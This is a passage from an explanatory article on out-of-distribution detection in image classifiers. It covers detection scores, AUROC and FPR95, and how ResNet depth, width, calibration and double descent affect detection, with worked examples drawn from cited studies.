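# Classifier depth, width and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs

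## Out-of-distribution detection and the size of a residual network

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same source and the same classes as the training data are in-distribution (ID). In image classification, an OOD input is usually a picture of something outside the model's list of classes. Without detection, the system labels the picture as one of the classes on that list. A system that detects such a picture can pass it to a person or use a cautious default, which matters in medical screening and self-driving cars.

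Much of the research on out-of-distribution detection uses residual networks, or ResNets, a family of image classifiers that Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2015. Engineers can build ResNets in almost any size, and adding layers, or channels in each layer, usually improves classification. It is less obvious that this also helps the network distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

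### What a classifier does with an unknown class

A classifier processes an image in two stages. Its many layers first condense the image into a list of numbers, the feature vector h. A final linear layer then computes one number for each class, the logit zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where the weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ come from training. The softmax function converts the logits into class probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

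These probabilities add up to one across the known classes whatever the image shows, so the network cannot output "none of these". Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, point out that in practice the probability is not spread evenly across the classes when the object is new. The exponential is part of the reason, since it gives a class whose logit is only 5 higher than another's about 148 times the probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, give the example of a model that confidently classifies a crab as "clapping".

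Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that the top probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, even when it is misleadingly high. This difference is enough to build a detector. The detector computes a score S(x) for each input x, meant to be higher for ID inputs, and compares it with a threshold λ. If S(x) ≥ λ, the system accepts the input and reports the classifier's label. Otherwise it rejects the input, which Roady and colleagues write as assigning it to an extra class, K + 1, after the K known ones. A common choice is to set λ so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which requires no OOD examples. A score that also requires no retraining of the classifier is called a post-hoc detector, and all the scores below are post-hoc.

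### Detection scores

The scores differ mainly in which part of the network they use. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which remains the standard baseline. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the largest logit instead, because a network with many similar classes divides its probability among them. A photograph of one dog breed may get a low top probability only because several other breeds look like it. The energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) uses all the logits.

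Two other common scores use h rather than the outputs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the training features of each class, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. Their score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre, which measures distance relative to the spread of the distribution in each direction. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use the distance to the k-th nearest training example, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

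| Score | Formula | Reads |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | maxᵢ pᵢ | outputs |
| Maximum logit | maxᵢ zᵢ | outputs |
| Energy | log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | outputs |
| Mahalanobis | maxᵢ −(h − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μᵢ) | features |
| k-nearest-neighbour | −‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖ | features |

Here μᵢ is the mean feature vector of class i, C is the shared covariance matrix, u = h/‖h‖ is the feature vector scaled to length one, and u₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest such vector in the training set. The minus signs turn a short distance into a high score. (Liu and colleagues define energy with the opposite sign and then threshold its negative, which comes to the same thing.)

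The three output scores are close relatives. Taking logarithms in the softmax formula gives

log MSP = maximum logit − energy score

so MSP discards the overall level of the logits. Add 3 to every logit and MSP stays where it was, while the other two scores rise by 3. Liu and colleagues illustrate the loss with two images and a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One image is from CIFAR-10 and the other from SVHN, a set of house numbers. Their top probabilities are 1.0 and 0.99, which hardly separates them, but their energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11.

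Energy may not outperform MSP on every network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) writes both scores as the maximum logit plus a second term, which is positive in energy and negative in MSP. The negative sign suited ResNet-50d, a variant of the 50-layer ResNet, while the positive sign suited MobileNetV3, a different architecture.

Most later detectors rework these ingredients. ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), uses only the outputs. It shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, divides the new logits by a constant such as 1,000, and takes the MSP of the result. NECO and GRAM use features. *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) divides the length of h along the main directions of the training features by the full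 length of h. For vision transformers, a different type of classifier, it multiplies this ratio by the maximum logit. According to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), GRAM uses statistics of the features at both shallow and deep layers.

The remaining detectors combine features and outputs. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) clips unusually large entries of h before the final layer computes the logits. ASH, from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022), sets most entries of h to zero, for instance 90%, and leaves, rescales or evens out the rest. ViM measures the part of h that lies outside the main directions of the training features and converts it into the logit of an imaginary extra class; a high softmax probability for that class marks the input as OOD. GradNorm, from *On the Importance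 of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), takes the divergence between the softmax output and a uniform distribution over the K classes, and measures the size of its gradient with respect to the network's weights. For the final-layer weight between feature hₐ and class i, that gradient is hₐ(pᵢ − 1/K), so GradNorm also combines features and outputs.

### Measuring the separation

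The share of correct decisions at one threshold depends on both the quality of the score and the choice of threshold. Researchers therefore report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel give a simpler interpretation of AUROC as the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 50%, and a score that separates ID from OOD inputs perfectly has an AUROC of 100%.

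Suppose four ID images score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and four OOD images score 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs to compare. The ID image at 0.95 beats all four OOD images, and so does the one at 0.90. The image at 0.80 beats three and the image at 0.60 beats two. That makes 13 wins in 16, an AUROC of 81.25%. (A tie would count as half a win.)

The second common measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only four ID images, the threshold must accept all of them, so it is set at the lowest ID score, 0.60. The OOD images at 0.85 and 0.70 are accepted, and FPR95 is 50%. If the lowest ID score were 0.40 instead, AUROC would fall slightly to 12/16, or 75%, but FPR95 would rise sharply to 75%, because it depends on the few ID inputs with the lowest scores.

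The two measures can rank detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on a CIFAR-10 network and tested it against SVHN, FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59%, but AUROC got slightly worse, falling from 91.89% to 90.96%. Results also vary widely between detectors on the same network. Djurisic and colleagues compared several on one ResNet-50, and AUROC averaged over four OOD test sets was 55.47% for Mahalanobis distance, 81.99% for MSP, 86.17% for energy, 92.95% for ReAct and 95.06% for one version of ASH. Any claim that larger networks detect better therefore has to specify both the measure and the detector.

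Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. If a wider network doubled every logit, the maximum logit would rank the images as before and its AUROC would not change. The AUROC of MSP might change, because doubling the logits can change the order in which MSP ranks the images.

Detection performance also depends on the choice of OOD images. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes more closely than far-OOD inputs do, and are generally harder to detect. For networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Krumpl and colleagues count the test sets SSB-Hard and NINCO as near-OOD, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD. Ben Ammar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used MSP to detect OOD images. They obtained an AUROC of 92.14% against SVHN, a set of house-number images, and 85.07% against CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs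 in 100 other classes.

The best detector can also change with the distance between the training and test images. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, MSP beat ViM on CIFAR-10 images, 75.35% to 67.61%, but lost to it on house numbers, 77.30% to 86.13%. Wang and colleagues warn that a common selection from the scene collections Places and SUN contains many images that are indistinguishable from in-distribution ones, and errors on those images are little use for judging a network of any size.

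### Depth, width and the ready-made ResNets

A ResNet is a stack of residual blocks. Each block receives a set of channels, which are grids of numbers that each record one kind of pattern across the image. It passes them through two or three convolutions, F, and adds the result to what came in:

output = x + F(x)

A simple non-linear function follows the addition. A block whose F is close to zero passes its input on almost unchanged, so extra blocks need not degrade what the earlier ones computed. This made it practical to train networks of more than a hundred layers.

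Depth is the number of layers or blocks in the network. Width is the number of channels per layer, and researchers often state it as k, the number of channels in the first stage. The standard ResNets for ImageNet have four stages, which in the simplest of these networks have k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, with k = 64. After the last stage, the network averages each channel over the image to get one number per channel, which gives a feature vector h of 8 × 64 = 512 numbers.

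Doubling the width of a residual network roughly quadruples its parameters, while doubling the number of blocks roughly doubles them. A 3×3 convolution has 9 weights for each pair of input and output channels, so a layer with c channels in and c channels out has 9c² weights. That is 36,864 weights with 64 channels and 147,456 with 128. The ratios are approximate because the first convolution always takes three colour channels as input and the final layer always outputs a fixed number of classes. The weights in these two layers only double when the width doubles, and they don't increase with depth. A network twice as wide therefore has about as many parameters as one four times as deep, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to a network's shape.

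Many comparisons of size use the series from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, which is available with weights pretrained on ImageNet. The number in each name is the number of convolutions inside the blocks plus two, for the first convolution and the final layer. ResNet-18, for example, has eight blocks of two convolutions each, which gives 8 × 2 + 2 = 18.

| Network | Blocks in the four stages | Convolutions per block | Length of h | Parameters (approx.) |
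|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 512 | 12 million |
| ResNet-34 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 2 | 512 | 22 million |
| ResNet-50 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 3 | 2,048 | 26 million |
| ResNet-101 | 3, 4, 23, 3 | 3 | 2,048 | 45 million |
| ResNet-152 | 3, 8, 36, 3 | 3 | 2,048 | 60 million |

The networks in this series differ in block type as well as depth. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both have sixteen blocks in the same arrangement, but ResNet-50 has sixteen more layers because each of its blocks has three convolutions instead of two. The "bottleneck" block of the larger networks uses a 1×1 convolution to reduce 4c channels to c, applies a 3×3 convolution to those, and expands them to 4c again with another 1×1 convolution. That takes 4c² + 9c² + 4c² = 17c² weights, compared with 18c² for the two 3×3 convolutions of the simpler block. The bottleneck block therefore has about as many weights but outputs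 four times as many channels, which increases h from 512 numbers to 2,048.

ResNet-18 produces 512 features and ResNet-50 produces 2,048, so the covariance matrix behind the Mahalanobis distance grows from about 262,000 entries to about 4.2 million, while the training set used to estimate them is no larger. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 logits, so with 2,048 features at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on any logit, whereas with 512 features there may be none. Wang and colleagues stress that movement along such directions doesn't change the classification but can still help to detect an OOD input. A difference between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 may therefore come from depth, block type or the longer feature vector. Comparing 18 with 34 layers, or 50 with 101, is much closer to a test of depth alone. Experiments on width have a similar problem, since a wider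 network of a given block type also has a longer h.

Researchers vary a network's capacity, meaning how complex a function it can fit, by changing its depth and width. With the training data held fixed, a change in capacity may affect detection, but it is harder to establish whether it does so by more than its effect on accuracy explains. Accuracy here is the share of ID test images that the network classifies correctly. Larger networks are often more accurate, and Hendrycks and Gimpel found that correctly classified images tend to get higher top probabilities than misclassified ones. A larger network could therefore have a higher AUROC simply because it misclassifies fewer ID images. If that were the whole effect, an engineer who could reach the same accuracy by training a smaller network better would have no reason to choose the larger one for detection.

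## Varying depth and width on half of ImageNet

Roady and colleagues tested the effect of size directly by training residual networks of different sizes on the same ImageNet images and then giving them all the same unfamiliar classes to detect. They described the experiment in their 2019 preprint and again, with small changes, in the journal version, *Are open set classification methods effective on large-scale datasets?* (Roady, Hayes and colleagues, 2020). Both papers mainly compare detectors, and the experiment on size takes up only a few paragraphs in each.

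### Training on 500 classes and testing on the other 500

Roady and colleagues randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves, trained on one and used the other as OOD inputs. All the photographs come from the same collection, so the halves differ in subject but hardly in style or resolution. ImageNet also has more than a hundred dog breeds, and a random split leaves dozens in each half. This is a near-OOD test, and Roady and colleagues treated it as the hardest of those they ran.

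They trained one series of networks with the width k fixed at 64 channels and depths from 10 to 152 layers, and another with the depth fixed at 18 layers and k from 16 to 128. The standard ResNet-18 falls within both ranges.

The width series probably spans a larger range of capacity than the depth series. If the networks followed the standard four-stage layout, the narrowest had about 0.8 million parameters and the widest about 45 million, nearly sixty times as many. Going from 10 to 152 layers raises the count about twelvefold, from 5 million to 59 million. Part of any improvement with depth could also come from a switch to bottleneck blocks above 34 layers, though Roady and colleagues do not say which blocks they used.

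Training followed a common ImageNet recipe of stochastic gradient descent with batches of 256 images and momentum of 0.9, for 90 passes through the data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten every 30 passes. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is 0.00005 in the preprint and 0.0001 in the journal version. Both versions report the same accuracy for ResNet-18, so one of the weight decay values may be an error.

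That accuracy was 78.04% on the 500 training classes, and the correct class was among the network's five most probable 94.10% of the time. For each detection test, Roady and colleagues drew 10,000 ID images and 10,000 OOD images, spread evenly over the classes. Besides the unseen ImageNet classes, the preprint used random noise and scenes from Places, minus the scene classes that overlap with ImageNet. The AUROCs for ResNet-18 in the preprint give a reference point for the whole experiment:

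| Detector | Unseen ImageNet classes | Places | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.5% | 82.3% | 97.6% |
| ODIN | 85.2% | 90.6% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 68.9% | 59.2% | 88.6% |

Replacing MSP with ODIN therefore added 6.7 percentage points on the unseen ImageNet classes without any change to the network. An engineer considering a larger network to improve detection would want to know whether it adds as much.

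### Detection improved along with accuracy

Accuracy and AUROC on the unseen classes both rose as the networks became deeper or wider. Roady and colleagues concluded that detection largely tracks accuracy, and saw no sign that extra depth or width does harm. The preprint reports the same pattern for Places. Neither version mentions a dip at intermediate sizes, which double descent (test error that rises and then falls again as capacity grows) might cause.

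The preprint also reports that two networks of different depth but similar accuracy detected OOD inputs about equally well. If this held generally, depth would help detection only by improving accuracy. But the preprint doesn't give the two depths or say how close the accuracies were. In a series that varies only depth, the networks most alike in accuracy are probably also close in depth, so they would be expected to have similar AUROCs whether detection depended on accuracy or on depth itself. A better test would compare a narrow, deep network with a wide, shallow one of matched accuracy. Roady and colleagues left the remark out of the corresponding section of the journal version.

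The experiment on size uses ordinary AUROC, which has no built-in link to accuracy, and this counts in favour of their conclusion. Elsewhere the journal version uses a variant that credits an accepted ID image only if the network also labels it correctly. That variant can never exceed the network's accuracy, so it would tend to rise with accuracy even if ID and OOD scores were no better separated.

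Roady and colleagues also connected detection with accuracy because of a ResNet-18 they trained on 217 classes of Places, which reached an accuracy of only 55.06%. Its AUROC with MSP was 58.9% on unseen Places classes, compared with 78.5% for the ImageNet network on unseen ImageNet classes. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one across sizes, because the training images differ too, and kinds of scene may resemble each other more than kinds of object do. Mahalanobis distance, however, had a higher AUROC on Places (71.4%) than on ImageNet (68.9%), so the link with accuracy may apply mostly to scores that use the network's outputs.

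### Missing numbers and missing repeats

Both versions present the results for different sizes only as a chart, with no table of AUROCs or accuracies, and the text does not state how many points of AUROC the largest network gained over the smallest. The phrase "tracks accuracy" describes the curves, and no correlation coefficient or regression supports it. A chart like this can show that two quantities rise together, but it is much less useful for judging whether capacity still has an effect after controlling for accuracy.

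Neither the text nor the caption gives the detection score used for the curves. MSP is the natural guess, but a trend found with MSP may not hold for Mahalanobis distance, because the two behaved so differently on ResNet-18. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities but left out OOD detection because the result depends on a detection method that may vary between models.

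In the journal version, Roady and colleagues describe drawing the two sets of 10,000 test images five times and averaging the results. With samples that large, an AUROC near 78% varies between draws with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, so averaging reduces an error that was already small. Neither version mentions training any network a second time. Each point on the chart may therefore come from a single training run, and the five repeats can't show how much the result would change if the network were trained from a different random start.

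The experiment is reasonable evidence that larger residual networks detect unseen classes at least as well as smaller ones on ImageNet with an ordinary training recipe, but it is weak evidence about the size of the gain.

### The earlier finding on calibration

There was some reason to expect the opposite result. Roady and colleagues took their design from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which had found a cost to depth and width. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right: of 100 images that it labels with a top probability of 0.8, about 80 should have the correct label. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the n test images into bins by top probability and compares accuracy with average top probability in each bin:

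ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − average top probabilityₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of images in bin m. All the images are ID, since accuracy is meaningless for classes the network wasn't trained on.

Guo and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-100, first varying depth with 64 channels per layer, then varying width with 14 layers. Their chart shows that ECE rose substantially as the networks grew, although classification error could fall. Their 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, while LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had 4.85%. Those two networks differ in many ways besides size, and Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality.

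Their explanation starts from the training loss, which for each image is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, even though the predicted class was already correct. A network that classifies nearly every training image correctly can therefore keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident, and a larger network has more capacity to do so. The confidence carries over to test images, including those it gets wrong. In one 110-layer ResNet, test error fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training when the loss on test images rose.

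Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, made this more precise by splitting calibration error on test images into the error on the training images and the additional error on new ones. Networks were typically well calibrated on their training images, and the additional error was no larger than the gap between training and test accuracy. A network that gets every training image right but only 75% of test images could therefore be miscalibrated by up to about 25 percentage points. Making the network smaller can improve calibration by narrowing the accuracy gap.

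### Later results on size and calibration

Later studies found a less regular relationship. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) evaluated 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Within most families, the larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images. In BiT, a family of ResNets, a 50-layer network had an ECE of 1.85%, and one with 101 layers and three times the width had 2.72%. (Both figures are for networks pretrained on ImageNet and then recalibrated by a method described below.) On images distorted by blur, noise and the like, the larger models were better calibrated in most families. These images still show the training classes, so the result concerns robustness rather than the detection of unknown classes.

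Minderer and colleagues also found that size could not explain the differences between model families. For the BiT networks, they found that changing the number of bins used to compute the ECE could turn the relationship between calibration error and classification error from positive to negative.

The dataset also matters. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) measured the calibration of 117,702 trained convolutional networks, most of them from a collection that varies the number of channels in each layer from 8 to 64. On CIFAR-10, calibration worsened as size increased among the smallest networks, then improved as size increased further. On a version of ImageNet with very small images, ECE rose from 3% to 8% as the networks became wider. The pattern that Guo and colleagues saw on CIFAR-100 therefore appears only in some settings.

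Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer image classifiers such as ConvNeXt were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images, giving probabilities that were too low. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer had 81.8% and 3.8%. These models differ in architecture, pretraining and much else, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared smaller vision-language models with larger ones of the same family on medical questions. The larger model was better calibrated in 8 of 15 comparisons and worse in 7.

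Training practice may account for some of this variety. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) points out that developers of image classifiers often continue training after the loss on test images has begun to rise, because accuracy is still improving. Guo and colleagues saw probabilities deteriorate during this same period, so a large network may be overconfident partly because its training continued past the point where the loss began to rise.

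### Why calibration can worsen while AUROC does not

Larger networks can be worse calibrated without being worse at detection, because calibration depends on the values of the probabilities, whereas AUROC depends only on their order. To illustrate, suppose that a small network gives the eight images from the earlier AUROC example the same scores as before, that a large network gives all of them higher scores, and that each network labels three of the four ID images correctly.

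| Image | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ID | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| OOD | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| ID | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| OOD | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| ID | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| OOD | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| OOD | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The small network's average top probability on the four ID images is 81.25% and its accuracy is 75%, so with all four in one bin, its ECE is 6.25%. The large network has the same accuracy but an average top probability of 95.75%, so its ECE is 20.75%. But the images are in the same order in both columns, so both networks have an AUROC of 13/16, or 81.25%.

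AUROC can even improve as calibration worsens. If the large network gave the last ID image 0.94 instead of 0.90, that image would rank above the OOD image at 0.93. AUROC would rise to 14/16, or 87.5%, while ECE would grow to 21.75%. Conversely, a network with 75% accuracy that gave every image a top probability of 0.75 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for detection, with an AUROC of 50%.

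*Beyond ECE* (2026) states the general proposition that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. The threshold, however, has to change with the scores. A threshold of 0.75 rejects three of the four OOD images in the small network's column but only one in the large network's. An engineer who replaces a network with a larger one and keeps the old threshold may find that detection gets worse for this reason alone.

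However, the rule doesn't cover every change in confidence. The usual remedy for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant T, chosen on held-out images so that the probabilities fit the true labels as well as possible. It reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet from 16.53% to 1.26%. Temperature scaling never changes an image's predicted label, but with more than two classes it can change the order of images under MSP. Suppose image A has one rival class, with a logit 2 below the top one, and image B has ten rivals, each with a logit 6 below. Their top probabilities are 0.88 and 0.98. With T = 2 they become 0.73 and 0.67, so A now ranks above B. Larger logits in a larger network could therefore raise or lower its AUROC with MSP.

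The effect is visible in practice. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) reports that temperature scaling consistently improved AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect predictions on ImageNet. A follow-up with 523 classifiers, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), found that the models whose AUROC improved were not necessarily those whose ECE improved. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found better calibration but no comparable gain in ranking on CIFAR-10 and a set of car photographs.

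Roady and colleagues tried temperature scaling on their own ResNet-18. A well-chosen temperature gave most of ODIN's advantage over MSP on the unseen ImageNet classes, but the best temperature for detection was not the one that minimised calibration error. Tuning a network for calibration may therefore sacrifice some detection performance.

Tao and colleagues compared calibration with OOD detection across 6,466 convolutional designs trained on CIFAR-10. They took their OOD images from SVHN and a noisy copy of CIFAR-10. Across designs of widely varying accuracy, they found no apparent correlation between ECE and AUROC. Only the SVHN images count as OOD in the sense used here, because the noisy copy shows the training classes. The designs also differ in how their layers connect rather than in width. Still, the result gives little reason to predict a network's detection performance from its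 calibration error.

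## Varying width on CIFAR-10 past the point of fitting every training example

Roady and colleagues saw no dip in detection as their networks grew, but those networks may all have been too small to show one. In some settings, test error rises as networks approach the size at which they can fit every training example, then falls as they grow larger. Detection could worsen and recover in the same way. Testing this requires networks both smaller and larger than that size, which is easier with CIFAR-10's 50,000 small training images than with ImageNet.

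### Double descent and the interpolation threshold

According to classical statistics, test error falls and then rises as a model gains capacity. It falls as the model captures more of the real patterns in the data, and rises when the model also fits accidents of the training set, such as wrong labels. Large neural networks seem to contradict the predicted rise. They have enough parameters to fit even random labels, yet making them larger still tends to improve accuracy.

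In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 after corrupting 15% of the training labels. As width grew, test error fell, rose to a peak and then fell again. Mikhail Belkin and other researchers had proposed the name "double descent" for this shape the year before, when they found it in simpler models. The peak lies at the interpolation threshold, the capacity at which a network first fits its training set almost without error.

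That capacity depends on the training procedure as well as on the network. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit:

EMC = max { n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε }

Here ε is a small tolerance, which they set to 0.1. A network is at the threshold when its EMC equals the number of training examples. Longer training raises the EMC, so a single network can cross the threshold during training. Wrong labels, additional training images and data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes) all make the training set harder to fit, which moves the threshold to larger networks.

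They hypothesise that extra capacity reduces test error when the EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, and can increase it only in between. They could not say in general how wide this middle range is. Their explanation for the peak is also informal. A network at the threshold has just enough capacity to fit all the training labels, so effectively only one solution does, and fitting a few wrong labels makes its other predictions worse. A larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, and training can find one where the wrong labels have little effect on other predictions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a related explanation, that a very flexible model generalises well as long as its training favours simple solutions, and reproduces double descent with a linear model.

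### Training ResNets with 1 to 128 channels

In *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether post-hoc detection also shows double descent. They followed the method of Nakkiran and colleagues and varied the width k from 1 to 128 at constant depth.

At each width they trained five networks from different random starts. They used Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for 4,000 passes through the data, compared with 90 passes for Roady and colleagues. Training this long gives a network of any width time to fit as much of the training set as it can. Before training, they randomly changed 20% of the training labels to make double descent easier to see, but left the test labels correct.

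They then computed ten detection scores for each network: MSP, maximum logit, energy, ReAct, ASH, NECO, ViM, Mahalanobis distance, KL-Matching and Residual. KL-Matching compares an image's class probabilities with the average probabilities for each class, and Residual is the feature-based part of ViM, used without the logits. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the OOD images came from CIFAR-100, SUN, Places365, iNaturalist, Textures and ImageNet-O, a set of photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence.

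ResNet-18 reached the interpolation threshold on CIFAR-10 at width k = 10 (about 270,000 parameters), and ResNet-34 reached it at k = 8 (about 330,000). The deeper network therefore needed fewer channels but more parameters. The standard ResNet-18, with k = 64, is far above the threshold.

### ResNet-18 below and above the threshold

As width grew, accuracy and AUROC both rose, dipped near the threshold and rose again. Scores that use the outputs, alone or together with features, showed this most consistently. The position of the dip varied somewhat between detectors and between OOD sets. The published tables give no AUROC at the threshold itself, so only the charts show how deep the dip was. Instead, the tables compare the best-performing width below the threshold with k = 128. For ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs (in %) were as follows:

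| Detector | CIFAR-100 | SUN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71.21 → 75.37 | 71.18 → 75.82 | 68.03 → 72.78 |
| Maximum logit | 69.76 → 73.65 | 70.64 → 72.51 | 65.06 → 64.43 |
| Energy | 67.58 → 73.61 | 69.11 → 72.46 | 62.28 → 64.35 |
| NECO | 69.92 → 75.28 | 70.39 → 75.60 | 67.56 → 73.18 |
| ViM | 64.61 → 71.54 | 66.54 → 74.44 | 77.88 → 81.02 |

The tables cover seven detectors and six OOD sets for ResNet-18, and the widest network had the higher AUROC in 41 of the 42 comparisons. The exception was the maximum logit on Textures, where AUROC fell by 0.63 percentage points. Results from different random starts had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so this is better read as no change, as is the gain of 2.07 points with energy on Textures. But the gain with MSP against CIFAR-100 was 4.16 points, with standard deviations below half a point at both widths.

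These gains are modest given that a ResNet-18 with k = 128 has more than 160 times as many parameters as one at the threshold. The choice of detector sometimes mattered more than width. On Textures, a narrow network with ViM (77.88%) did better than the widest network with MSP (72.78%).

The widest network was also more accurate, with 1.08 times the accuracy of the narrow one. The best accuracy Ben Ammar and colleagues report for ResNet-18 in this experiment is 83.40%. If the widest network reached it, accuracy rose by about six points between the two widths. The comparison therefore shows that detection is better above the threshold than below it, but not whether it improves by more than the gain in accuracy would explain.

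ResNet-34 gave similar curves with slightly higher AUROCs, and ResNet-18 behaved much the same when trained on CIFAR-100. Ben Ammar and colleagues also varied depth at a fixed width and again found a dip.

### A plain convolutional network and two transformers

Passing the threshold helps less reliably in other architectures. Ben Ammar and colleagues ran the same comparison on a four-stage convolutional network (CNN) and on two transformers, which divide an image into patches. The vision transformer (ViT) computes how every patch relates to every other, while Swin mostly relates patches within small windows.

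| Network | Accuracy ratio | MSP | Energy | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.08 | 71.21 → 75.37 | 67.58 → 73.61 | 64.61 → 71.54 |
| CNN | 0.99 | 74.33 → 72.68 | 70.78 → 70.24 | 69.23 → 70.25 |
| Swin | 1.07 | 61.89 → 65.44 | 55.52 → 66.92 | 55.95 → 68.89 |
| ViT | 0.89 | 65.18 → 62.96 | 63.08 → 66.79 | 64.81 → 66.34 |

The accuracy ratio is the widest network's accuracy divided by that of the best network below the threshold. The other columns show AUROCs against CIFAR-100.

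The extra width did not improve the plain CNN's accuracy, and several of its detection scores became much worse. Its AUROC with the maximum logit fell from 72.98% to 60.13% on SUN, and from 62.01% to 45.56% on Textures, which is below chance. Yet with MSP, a narrow CNN detected CIFAR-100 images almost as well as the widest ResNet-18 (74.33% against 75.37%). Ben Ammar and colleagues conclude that small networks are often very good detectors, which is useful where memory or computing power is scarce.

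The ViT's accuracy fell by about a tenth, but its AUROC rose in 37 of 42 comparisons. With NECO on SUN, for example, it rose from 67.61% to 75.89%. Four of the five declines were with MSP. In this architecture, detection tracked accuracy only when the detector was MSP, and not always then. This result may not hold for ResNets, because transformers usually need pretraining on a large dataset to classify small photographs well, and these had none. The transformers also did not fully pass the threshold, since even the widest misclassified more than 4% of its training images.

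Ben Ammar and colleagues connect the differences between architectures to how tightly the features of each class cluster.

### Why Mahalanobis distance and Residual behave differently

Mahalanobis distance and Residual often showed no double descent on the convolutional networks. Past the threshold, both usually had an AUROC below 50% or barely above it, except for ResNet-18 on Textures. They also rose and fell together as width changed, on every architecture and OOD set. This is surprising because Mahalanobis distance depends on the class centres, while Residual does not use the classes.

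The wrong labels may explain this. To fit a photograph of a cat labelled "dog", a network has to place the photograph's features near those of dogs. But Ben Ammar and colleagues used the true labels to compute the class means and covariance matrix for Mahalanobis distance, so the photograph still counts as a cat. With one label in five wrong, every class has members scattered among the clusters of the other nine. This gives the covariance matrix a large variance along the directions that separate the classes, so differences along those directions add little to the distance. The distance therefore depends mostly on the directions in which the training features hardly vary, which are roughly the ones Residual measures.

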